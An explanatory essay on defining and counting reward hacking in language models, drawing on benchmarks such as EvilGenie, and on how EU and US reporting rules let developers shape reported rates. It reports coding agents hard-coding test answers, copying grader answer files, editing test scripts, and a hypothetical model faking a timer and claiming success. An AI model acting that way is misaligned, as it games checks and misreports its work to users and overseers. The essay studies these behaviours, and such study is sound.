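# How AI developers could game regulatory definitions of reward hacking

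## What reward hacking is and how a rate of it is produced

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores well on a measure in a way the measure's designer did not intend, without achieving the designer's aim. Researchers first collected examples from simulated worlds, such as a boat in a racing game that circled to pick up points and never finished the course. Since late 2024, they have reported many more from large language models, especially those that write software.

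A regulator that wants developers to report reward hacking, or to keep it below some level, needs a definition and a number. A developer can then improve its number by changing the model or by changing how it counts reward hacking. There is no publicly known case of a firm deliberately gaming a legal definition of reward hacking, so whether and how firms would do it must partly be inferred from measurements of AI systems and the record of other regulated industries. The measurements come first here because even a well-intentioned developer has to make several choices before it can publish a rate.

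Suppose a company asks a coding agent (a language model that can open files, edit them and run programs) for a program that sorts lists, and checks the work with ten tests. The agent finds the file that holds the tests and writes a program that recognises the ten inputs and prints the stored answers, which programmers call hard-coding. The program passes all ten tests but fails on an eleventh list. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) describes an early real case of a similar kind. GenProg, a system that evolved computer code, was supposed to sort a list but returned an empty one, because the checker tested only whether the output was in order.

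Coding agents get much of their skill from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly, a program scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is nearly always a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the examples of user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing tests as a proxy for working code. If a cheat raises the score, training makes the model more likely to use it again.

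There is some evidence that this happens. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave the same tasks to two DeepSeek models that share an architecture and their initial training. The one whose later training relied mainly on worked examples exploited a loophole in 0.6% of runs, and the one whose later training relied on reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. (The later training of the two models differed in other ways too, so the comparison cannot pin the whole gap on reinforcement learning.)

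Some writers use "reward hacking" only for what happens during training. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) point out in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* that others use it for any exploitation of a score, including by a finished model working for a customer. The wider sense is probably more useful for a public rule, since customers and inspectors deal with the finished model.

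### Three definitions

The informal definition leaves open what makes a score a reasonable stand-in to begin with, and how bad a result must be to count as a hack and not just a mediocre outcome. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, remarks that people more or less know reward hacking when they see it. That standard is too loose for counting hacks, and researchers have proposed stricter definitions.

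Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered the first formal one in 2022. It concerns a pair of reward functions, that is, two rules for awarding points. Let π be a policy (a complete rule for choosing actions), and let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the points that it earns on average under each reward function. The pair is hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, with

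J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If J₁ is the proxy and J₂ is the real aim, the condition means that some change of behaviour would raise the proxy and damage the aim. The paper's example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, all equally important to the owner. If the robot earns points only for the attic, the pair is hackable, because switching from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises its score from zero to one but leaves one clean room instead of two. If it earns points for both the attic and the bedroom, the pair is not hackable, even though the proxy still omits the kitchen, because no change of behaviour raises the score and reduces the number of clean rooms.

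Harmless proxies of this kind are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can randomise, so that behaviour can shift by any small amount, a pair is unhackable only if one of the reward functions is constant or both rank all policies in the same order. For policies that can take the past into account, the core of the argument is short. If the pair is unhackable, every policy matches some mixture of the best and worst policies on the proxy, and some mixture of them on the real aim. If those two mixtures differed, a mixture halfway between them would beat the policy on one score and lose to it on the other, which would make the pair hackable. The two mixtures must therefore be the same for every policy, so both scores rank policies in the same order.

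In practice, then, nearly every score a developer could use is hackable in this sense. This is useful for someone designing a score to know, because it covers hacks that no model has found yet. But an inspector can't count hackability across runs, because it is a property of two scoring rules taken together, not of a single run of a model.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that the condition is too strict to tell good proxies from bad ones. They bring in a base policy, the ordinary behaviour that the designer had in mind when choosing the score. A proxy, on their definition, has to correlate with the true reward over the situations and actions that arise under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π, optimised for such a proxy, does worse on the true reward R than the base policy does:

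J(π, R) < J(π_base, R).

They illustrate this with simulated motorway traffic in which a few self-driving cars can influence the flow. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short journeys because the two go together among human drivers. When the researchers trained the cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway ran freely while drivers on the ramps sat still. The true reward (the negative of total commuting time) fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to about −57,380.

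The remaining definition comes from *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, which the evaluators Hamin and Edelman wrote for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST. The paper defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what evaluators want a task to measure and how they built it, in a way that makes the measurement invalid. One form is solution contamination, in which the model obtains the answer. Another is grader gaming, in which the model satisfies the automatic grader without doing the task. A model can cheat without breaking a stated rule. In its background to the work, NIST explains that the evaluator's intent determines what counts as cheating, and that its staff do not try to establish whether the model understood that its behavior was unwanted.

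A hypothetical example shows how these definitions can disagree about the same model. Suppose a model passes the tests on 40 of 100 programming tasks, all with working programs. After further training, it passes on 90, with 60 working programs and 30 hard-coded ones. NIST's definition counts 30 cases of cheating in 100. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition counts no reward hacking if the true reward is the number of working programs and the earlier model is the base policy, because 60 is more than 40. If the base policy had instead produced 70 working programs, the same definition would count the trained model as reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues' definition gives the same answer before and after the extra training. Under it, "tests passed" and "programs that work" are a hackable pair, provided that some other policy would pass fewer tests but produce more working programs than the trained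 model.

NIST's definition also does not obviously cover some cases. The cars on the on-ramps did what their reward function rewarded and made other people's journeys worse, without copying answers or fooling an examiner. Conversely, NIST's definition plainly counts it as cheating when a model exploits a test that never tracked its aim, while Laidlaw and colleagues would not consider such a test a proxy.

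The hardest runs to count are those in which a model gets the right answer in the wrong way. In one run that Thaman describes, OpenAI's o3 had to search a large log file for certain records. It listed the folder, found a file of correct answers stored for the benchmark's grader, and copied them out in two steps instead of the roughly eight needed to search the log. Thaman scores such a run as a success and also logs it as an exploit. The run is good enough for someone who only needs the records, but it doesn't show whether the model can search logs.

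Other evaluators define reward hacking differently. NDTV's *Leading AI Models Cheat But Don't See It As Wrongdoing*, a report on tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes cheating as acting outside the scope of a task or against its explicit rules. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count an action only if it scores highly and developers or users did not intend it, which excludes attempts that earn nothing. Thaman, by contrast, records attempts to crash the grader even though they earn no credit, which seems right if the goal is to learn what a model is inclined to do.

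### Five choices behind a rate

To measure a rate of reward hacking, a developer runs a model on a set of tasks, uses a detector (hidden tests, a check for altered files, an AI judge or a human reviewer) to flag runs, and divides the number of flagged runs by a total, such as the number of runs. The true rate is the share of runs in which reward hacking occurred under a stated definition, whether or not anyone detected it. The reported rate is the share that the developer publishes. The gap between the two depends on which behaviours the developer counts, which tasks it runs, which detector it uses, which total it divides by, and how it settles doubtful cases.

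EvilGenie, a benchmark by Gabor and colleagues, illustrates these choices well because the paper gives enough detail for readers to recount the results themselves. It has 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest questions. For each problem, the agent gets a folder with the problem statement, a solution template, a file of test cases with their expected answers, and a script that runs the tests. The agent has ten minutes and may read, change or run anything in the folder, so cheating is easy. Gabor and colleagues hold back 30% of the tests (at most ten per problem) without telling the agent.

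The paper tested three commercial agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results given here come from its May 2026 revision. Newer models have since overtaken these 2025 models, so the results are useful for showing how counting works but of little use for judging current products.

The rate depends most on which behaviours are counted. Gabor and colleagues count hard-coding as reward hacking, along with any tampering that makes the tests easier to pass. They treat heuristic solutions separately. These programs take a structured shortcut that gets many test cases right without solving the problem. For instance, a program might work out small inputs properly and answer 0 for every large one, because 0 is usually correct. Gabor and colleagues call this misaligned behaviour but not reward hacking, since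 a heuristic might be the agent's best effort.

On the 145 problems with sound tests, Claude Code hard-coded answers in 3 runs and gave heuristic solutions in 30. Its reward hacking rate for these same runs is 2.1% if only hard-coding counts and 22.8% if heuristics count as well. The choice also changes how firms compare. Codex had one hard-coded run and one heuristic run, so Claude Code's rate is three times Codex's under the strict count and more than sixteen times under the wide one. Both counts are defensible. The wide count is reasonable because the customer lacks a correct program in either case, and the strict count is reasonable because a student who hands in a partial solution to a hard problem is not usually cheating.

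The choice of tasks matters nearly as much. Nine of the 154 problems had flawed tests: the grader accepted only one output where several were valid, or a test case contradicted the problem statement. An honest program has little chance of passing some of these. Hard-coding was much more common on these nine problems, with 4 runs in 9 for Codex, 3 for Claude Code and 2 for Gemini. With so few problems, each run shifts the rate by 11 percentage points, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. If Codex's developer left the nine problems out, it could report a rate of 0.7% (1 run in 145). With them in, it would have to report 3.2% (5 in 154). One can argue for excluding them because a problem with broken tests measures something odd, or for including them because programmers meet broken tests all the time and customers would want to know how an agent behaves when it does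 too.

Rates also vary between benchmarks. ImpossibleBench is a set of problems with deliberately wrong or contradictory tests, so a model can pass only by cheating. Gabor and colleagues cite its rates on contest problems as about 0% for GPT-5 and about 5% for Claude Sonnet 4, compared with the 44% and 33% they found on the nine flawed problems. They suggest that models may be more likely to hard-code an answer that is valid but unexpected than one that is wrong. CheatBench, a 2026 benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, plants a ready-made answer near each task without forbidding its use. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of certain game tasks and in 100% of knowledge-work tasks such as writing reports, according to Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026). An average over those two kinds of task could be almost anything from 5% to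 100%, depending on the mix.

Hidden tests are used to detect reward hacking because a program that passes the visible tests but fails a hidden one has probably been fitted to the visible ones. This method flags 6 of Claude Code's 145 runs: one hard-coded program, three heuristic ones, and two legitimate ones that ran too slowly. It misses two of the three hard-coded runs because the agent had stored answers to only a few test cases and failed even the visible tests. (The paper gives the number of such runs as two in its table but three in its text.) The method also misses 27 of the 30 heuristic programs, three of which passed every visible and hidden test.

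A check for altered files errs differently, by flagging harmless deletions. Gabor and colleagues' version flags any edit or deletion, and according to the table it flagged 6 of Gemini's 145 runs. In five of those six, the agent deleted the test script after passing the tests, apparently out of a trained habit of tidying up.

AI judges did better. Gabor and colleagues gave a judge model the problem and the finished program and had it classify the program as a hack, a heuristic or a legitimate attempt. GPT-5, as the judge, classified 4.5% of Claude Code's runs as hacks, or 25.3% if heuristics are counted too. Seven judges given the same 308 runs by Codex and Claude Code reported between 7 and 12 cases of reward hacking, so the rate ranged from 2.3% to 3.9% depending only on the judge. Gabor and colleagues conclude that judges are highly effective in clear cases and that hidden tests add little.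 That conclusion rests on 12 confirmed cases, and they concede that contest problems are probably easier to judge than large bodies of code. They also did not review every unflagged run by hand, so their human-checked rates are a lower bound.

The rate of reward hacking depends on which runs are included in the denominator. The hidden tests flagged 6 of Claude Code's runs, which is 4.1% of all 145 problems or 8.6% of the 70 runs that passed the visible tests. (The paper reports 4.2% and 8.7% because it adds up rounded shares.) The smaller figure measures how often an agent given a problem ends up with a suspicious program. The larger one measures how often a program that passes the visible tests is still suspicious, which matters more to a buyer.

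Developers do not always make clear which of these rates they are publishing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the report published with a model, describing its tests and risks) also gives results for Sonnet 4 on a set of coding tasks prone to reward hacking. Sonnet 4 failed the hidden tests in 5% of cases and set off a classifier in 14%. Gabor and colleagues note that they cannot tell whether the 5% is a share of all tasks or only of those on which the model passed the visible tests. They also cannot tell whether the classifier counts heuristics, and Anthropic released neither the tasks nor data on the classifier's accuracy. EvilGenie's own rates are 4.1% and 8.6%, so the two sets of tests may agree well or rather badly, depending on which kind of rate the 5% is.

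Other evaluators use different denominators. Cursor, a maker of coding software, had an AI auditor examine 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a software benchmark. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution instead of working it out, as Rogero reports. If half of the runs had succeeded, that would be about 32% of all runs. Hamin and Edelman give NIST's figures as the share of all logged runs that succeeded through cheating. These range from 0.1% to 4.8% by benchmark and type of cheating, and Hamin and Edelman label them lower bounds. Comparing Cursor's 63% with NIST's 4.8% would therefore mean comparing shares of different totals, as well as different models and tasks.

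Some cases are doubtful even when everything else is fixed. In one run, Gemini edited the test script after a failed attempt, which it blamed on the way the script handled input and output, and the edit removed the time limit. Its final program was correct and also passed under the original script. Gabor and colleagues decided to count this as reward hacking, and that decision accounts for all of Gemini's 0.7% on the sound problems. In two other runs, an agent calculated the right answer and then hard-coded the number of decimal places that the tests expected. GPT-5, acting as judge, flagged both, but the human reviewers overruled it. The distinction in the judge's instructions is narrow, with hard-coded outputs for known inputs listed as reward hacking, and detecting a test pattern in order to return a stored answer listed as a shortcut that may be valid.

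Thaman checked an automatic classifier by hand on 50 runs that it had flagged and 50 that it had not. He disagreed with it on three of the flagged runs. In all three, the model had listed a folder containing forbidden information but didn't use the information. An error of three in fifty is small, but many of the rates in this field are based on only a handful of runs, so a few such judgments can double a rate or reduce it to zero.

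The table collects the rates that one agent's runs support. The counts follow from the published percentages.

| Claude Code with Sonnet 4 on EvilGenie: what counts | Runs | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded answers | 3 | 145 sound problems | 2.1% |
| Hard-coded or heuristic | 33 | 145 sound problems | 22.8% |
| Flagged by hidden tests | 6 | 145 sound problems | 4.1% |
| Flagged by hidden tests | 6 | 70 runs that passed the visible tests | 8.6% |
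| Hard-coded answers | 3 | 9 flawed problems | 33.3% |
| Hard-coded answers | 6 | all 154 problems | 3.9% |
| Hard-coded or heuristic | 38 | all 154 problems | 24.7% |
| Flagged by GPT-5 as strict reward hacking | 7 | all 154 problems | 4.5% |
| Flagged by GPT-5, heuristics included | 39 | all 154 problems | 25.3% |

### How common reward hacking was in 2026

Studies from 2026 agree that reward hacking is widespread in recent models, but the rates they report vary greatly. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that on hard problems the leading coding models tend to obtain the answer instead of deriving it. Infobae reported that CheatBench's rates at its launch in September ranged from 48.2% for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5% for xAI's Grok 4.6. The security company Gray Swan published results on 1 December that ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti's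 *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself, according to Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë*. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 4.1% in Gray Swan's tests, while IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives its CheatBench rate as 11%.

The evidence is mixed on whether reward hacking increases as models become more capable. According to Rogero's summary of the findings, Cursor saw more reward hacking in more capable models, except among OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench showed the same pattern, except among Claude models, while SpecBench, a benchmark of long coding tasks, showed less reward hacking in more capable models. Task difficulty may partly explain these differences. Thaman tested 13 models, mostly from 2025, and found rates between 0% and 13.9%, but the models that hardly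 ever cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions of them. Gabor and colleagues found that rates fell from one Anthropic reasoning model to the next on a fixed set of problems, but could not rule out that the newer models were cheating on harder problems instead.

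## What laws and codes ask developers to report

No law, code or technical standard known to be in force by December 2026 uses the words "reward hacking" or sets a limit on it. The term is absent from California's law on advanced AI and from the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice, two of the most detailed texts in the field. (State laws and technical standards are numerous, so one that uses the term could have escaped notice.)

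These rules can still cover reward hacking through broader terms, such as "deception", "propensities" and "misalignment with human intent". The developer is usually the first to decide whether a given run of a model fits one of these terms.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", meaning that the models are among the most capable and could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out commitments that these companies can sign to show that they meet those duties. Signing is optional, and companies may demonstrate compliance by other suitable methods, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The overview also states that the Commission's powers to request information, gain access to models and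 order recalls apply from 2 August 2026.

The Code lists a model's propensities, or behavioural tendencies, among the possible sources of systemic risk. They include "misalignment with human intent", "lack of performance reliability" and a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, for example to deceive. Reward hacking fits "misalignment with human intent" almost by definition. But a company only has to consider these propensities as potential sources of systemic risk. If it concludes that its model's hard-coded test answers don't contribute to any such risk, it has to give the regulator little more than a high-level description of how the model tends to behave.

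The Code's definition of deception is broader than the everyday one because it covers "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others", whether or not the model meant to mislead anyone. A coding agent that hard-codes its answers and announces that all tests pass leaves its user believing that the program works. Whether it does so "systematically" presumably depends on how often it happens, and the Code gives no figure. The choice of count therefore matters here too, because a developer could more easily deny that Claude Code's behaviour on EvilGenie was systematic by citing its 2.1% rate than its 22.8% rate.

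Before putting a model on the market, a signatory sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and describe the tasks and how the company scored them. That would probably clear up doubts like the one about the denominator of Anthropic's 5% figure, but only for the AI Office and only for evaluations that count as relevant. The public gets only a summary, and only as far as one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

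The signatory also has to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five is a small number for catching an occasional cheat. If a model reward hacks in 5% of runs, the chance that five random runs include at least one case is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23.

The AI Office can ask for more samples, and 59 would raise the chance of finding a hack to about 95%, assuming the reader recognises it. Signatories must also hand over runs that materially inform the understanding of a risk, but only the signatory has seen all the runs and can pick these out.

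Release decisions depend on "systemic risk tiers", which each signatory defines for itself. The tiers must be measurable and must refer to the model's capabilities, but considering its propensities is optional. A company could therefore define its tiers entirely by capabilities, in which case no rate of reward hacking would move a model into a higher tier. But the company would have to justify its tiers to the AI Office, and the Code instructs signatories to read its commitments in light of their purpose.

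Reward hacking also matters under the Code because it can distort measurements, and this may be the stronger basis for expecting companies to look for it. The Code requires evaluations to have "internal validity", meaning results are as accurate as possible and free of faults in method that could undermine them. A model that copies an answer file can score well on a test of a skill it lacks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to exploit loopholes in evaluations and to tell tests from real use, and warned that dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed as a result. A company may have to look for reward hacking to trust its own capability tests, even if it considers the behaviour harmless. The Code lists close inspection of the record of a run as one way to show validity.

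Signatories generally also need independent outside evaluators. A company does not need them if its model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it searches early and finds no qualified evaluators.

The Code's rules on serious incidents capture little reward hacking because they apply only when harm occurs. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure involving its model, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. If an agent fakes its test results thousands of times without causing any of these outcomes, the signatory has no incident to report. Signatories send the AI Office data on near misses only if the near misses form a pattern that seems connected with an actual incident.

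### California and New York

California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", who have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties.

The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires these large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", a policy on how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of these risks, which they can do in a system card. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident"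 within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could break this rule if it published a reward hacking rate it knew was too low as evidence that its model posed no such risk. A rate based on a narrow but openly stated definition would be much harder to challenge.

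New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. State lawmakers first passed a different text, then replaced much of it with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The two laws now share their thresholds for computing power and revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, less time than California does, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

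New York could perhaps specify by rule which kinds of cheating count as deceptive, and that could matter a good deal for reward hacking. The state is setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services to implement its law, and IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, notes that the office may adopt rules as needed. California's law has no equivalent for incidents. It requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to three definitions each year, but those definitions determine which models and companies the law covers, not which events companies must report.

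| | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers report | Model Reports with evaluation results; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Their own framework; summaries of risk assessments; critical safety incidents within 15 days | Their own framework; transparency reports; critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Who defines the terms | The Code defines incidents; signatories define risk tiers | The statute defines incidents; developers write the framework | The statute defines incidents, and a state office can add rules; developers write the framework |
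| Who checks | AI Office; independent evaluators, with exceptions | Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports; no compulsory audit | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Consequences | The Commission can demand information or access and order recalls | Up to $1 million per violation, in a case brought by the attorney general | The attorney general enforces the law; individuals cannot sue under it |

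Other American measures differ mainly in who does the checking. Illinois' SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028, and California's legislature has considered two bills on outside assessment of AI, SB 813 and AB 1405. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it carries no legal penalty for a company that departs from it.

### A close reading of SB 53's deception clause

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: death or injury from stolen or altered model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), death or injury from loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer, even if no harm results, and is the most likely of the four to cover reward hacking. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements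 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) shows that New York has adopted the same wording for this kind of incident.

Suppose a developer asks its model to make a training program run faster. The model leaves the program unchanged, alters the timer so that the program appears to take half as long, and reports success. This is reward hacking by any of the usual informal definitions. Whether it is also a critical safety incident depends on five phrases in that term's definition.

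The model must have used "deceptive techniques". This sensibly keeps honest mistakes, which are very common, out of the reports. But the statute doesn't define the phrase. Tampering with a timer and claiming success looks deceptive, while hard-coding ten answers in a file that the engineers will read anyway looks less so. It's also unclear whether a technique can be deceptive if nobody can show that the model meant to mislead. Neither NIST's definition of cheating nor the EU Code's definition of deception requires intent.

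The deception must be "against the frontier developer". This is because the law is about catastrophic risk, and the developer is the party best placed to contain a dangerous model. The timer case qualifies because the model misled the developer's own engineers. If the same model had fooled a bank's engineers in the same way, the clause would not apply. In commercial use, much of the cheating that Gabor and colleagues measured would mislead a customer.

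Next, the model must have acted "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of the developer. This separates cheating at a task from interfering with safeguards. A developer could argue that a timer measures performance and is neither a control nor a monitor. That argument is weaker if the company automatically adopts any change that the timer shows to be faster, because the timer is then the only check on the model's work before it enters the company's systems. Automated tests and AI judges are also hard to classify, because the same tool may grade a model's work during training and later guard against bad changes. The word "to" is also open to dispute, because a developer could say that the model was trying to get a high score and that any damage to oversight was a side effect.

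The clause then excludes anything that happens within "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Without this exception, the developers that tested their models hardest would have the most incidents to report, and some would probably test less. Read naturally, the exception is quite narrow. It would not cover a test of programming skill in which a model deceived its overseers, because nobody designed that test to bring out deception. It would not cover the timer case either, which arose in ordinary work. But the developer decides what its evaluations are for, and could describe much of its internal testing as a search for misbehaviour of every kind. Results from benchmarks that deliberately make cheating easy, such as EvilGenie, would probably fall outside the reporting duty, although they are among the best evidence on how often models cheat.

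Finally, the model must have acted "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", so developers don't have to report every faked test result. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

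This phrase also leaves developers the most discretion. The statute doesn't define the baseline for measuring the increase in risk, how large an increase is material, or what counts as demonstrating it. One engineer might say that a false timing endangers nobody. Another might say that a model that lies to its overseers about a timer could also lie to them about a security test, and that the law was meant to collect this kind of early warning. Both positions are reasonable, and the developer chooses between them before anyone outside the company hears of the case.

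A developer could therefore decline to report the timer case without acting in bad faith. An incident report includes the date, a short description, why the event qualifies, and whether it arose from internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to list events it considered and ruled out. A doubtful decision not to report might still be discovered, because members of the public can also file reports and SB 53 protects staff responsible for such risks who report violations to the attorney general. The attorney general could then seek a penalty for failure to report, but would presumably have to show that the event satisfied every part of the clause.

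### How the clause changed

The July 2025 version of the bill did not require materially increased catastrophic risk. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing that month, gives a version that ends after the exception for evaluations. Under that wording, the timer case would have been a much stronger candidate for a report. By early September, the bill included the risk requirement and defined two other kinds of incident more narrowly. Unauthorised access to a model's weights counted only if it led to death or injury, and loss of control no longer counted if it damaged only property.

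The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis says legislators had narrowed the bill in several ways "to address opposition concerns". The changes included limiting certain kinds of incident to those that result in harm, narrowing various definitions, dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030, exempting false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The analysis lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless it was amended, while Anthropic supported it.

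This is good evidence that opposition, much of it from industry groups, led to narrower definitions. It is not evidence that any company asked for the qualifier on deception, because the analysis does not attribute that phrase to anyone. At least one change broadened the bill, by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50. There is no sign that anyone had rates of reward hacking in mind, although the committee's staff knew of the behaviour. Their analysis describes, under loss of control, the racing boat that circled for points and chess-playing models that tried to hack their opponents when they were losing.

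New York's text also became narrower. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* says that under the earlier version, a reportable "safety incident" could include a model autonomously doing something other than what a user had requested, if the event suggested that the model could cause critical harm. That wording did not require the model to deceive the developer or anyone else, so it would have applied to reward hacking more easily.

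### Laws that rely on a developer's own framework

SB 53 regulates developers in two ways. Its incident clause uses a term that the legislature defines and a court can eventually interpret. Under its framework provisions, the developer writes its own policy on catastrophic risk and must follow it. The September analysis calls this a "very light-touch approach" that prescribes no particular standards and has developers explain whether and how they assess and manage these risks.

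The second method is defensible. Researchers disagree on how to define reward hacking, and a definition fixed by statute in 2025 might have been out of date a year later. Developers know their own systems best and can revise a framework faster than a legislature can amend a law. They also have to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If a standards body adopted a definition of reward hacking, a developer could write it into its framework and become bound by it.

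The weakness of this method is that a developer takes on more legal risk by making a precise promise. For example, one company might promise in its framework not to release a model that hard-codes answers in more than 5% of runs on a named set of tasks, as judged by a named detector. Another might promise to monitor reward hacking and respond as appropriate. If both then release models with a rate of 12% on that measure, the first company has broken its framework and could face a penalty of up to $1 million, while the second has very likely complied with its own. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. SB 53 did not require either company to mention reward hacking at all unless the company considered it part of a catastrophic risk.

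Most of the frameworks that companies had published by 2025 were closer to the vague promise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%, so the field's youth doesn't fully explain the low scores.

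Several findings concern how firmly a framework could bind a developer. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which would let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments. Plans for dealing with loss of control, the part of a framework where reward hacking would most naturally belong, mainly described research still to be done. Some companies had also weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

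Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are more useful for a company's own planning than for helping outsiders hold it to account. They add that it remains legally unclear what would count as breaking a framework under SB 53. Their scoring involved judgment and covered what companies had committed to in writing, not whether they acted on it, so a company may manage risk better or worse than its framework suggests. They also assessed commitments on catastrophic risk in general, not on reward hacking. A fairly safe inference is that commitments on reward hacking would be no more precise, since developers have been working on thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks for longer.

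The EU Code deals with some of these problems. It requires each signatory to use measurable tiers, have a framework that is at least state of the art, and include a log of what changed and why with each revision. The AI Office sees the framework without redactions. But the signatory still chooses what the tiers measure, and the Code does not require any tier to measure how often a model cheats.

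## The argument that firms will game the measure

The discretion that these rules leave to developers matters mainly because developers may not use it neutrally. The usual reason for expecting this is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The economist Charles Goodhart was chief adviser to the Bank of England. His original 1975 version of Goodhart's law, quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" at a conference in Sydney, according to his own account, reproduced in the blog post *goodharts law* (2018). Economic relationships had weakened in the turbulent years of 1973 and 1974, but the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the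 monetary quantities that central banks had chosen as targets.

The reason, according to a University of Cambridge page on the law, is that financial institutions can easily devise new types of assets. If a central bank restricts one kind of deposit, for example, banks can offer a slightly different kind that the restriction doesn't cover. Goodhart's own case therefore already involved firms working around a definition. The popular wording, about measures and targets, came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces it to Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern.

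Campbell's law comes from research on why social programmes often fail to have their intended effects (Campbell, 1976, *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*). It holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to distort the process it is meant to monitor. Campbell's wording is closer than Goodhart's to the worry about AI developers because it concerns people corrupting a measure, not just a correlation that fades.

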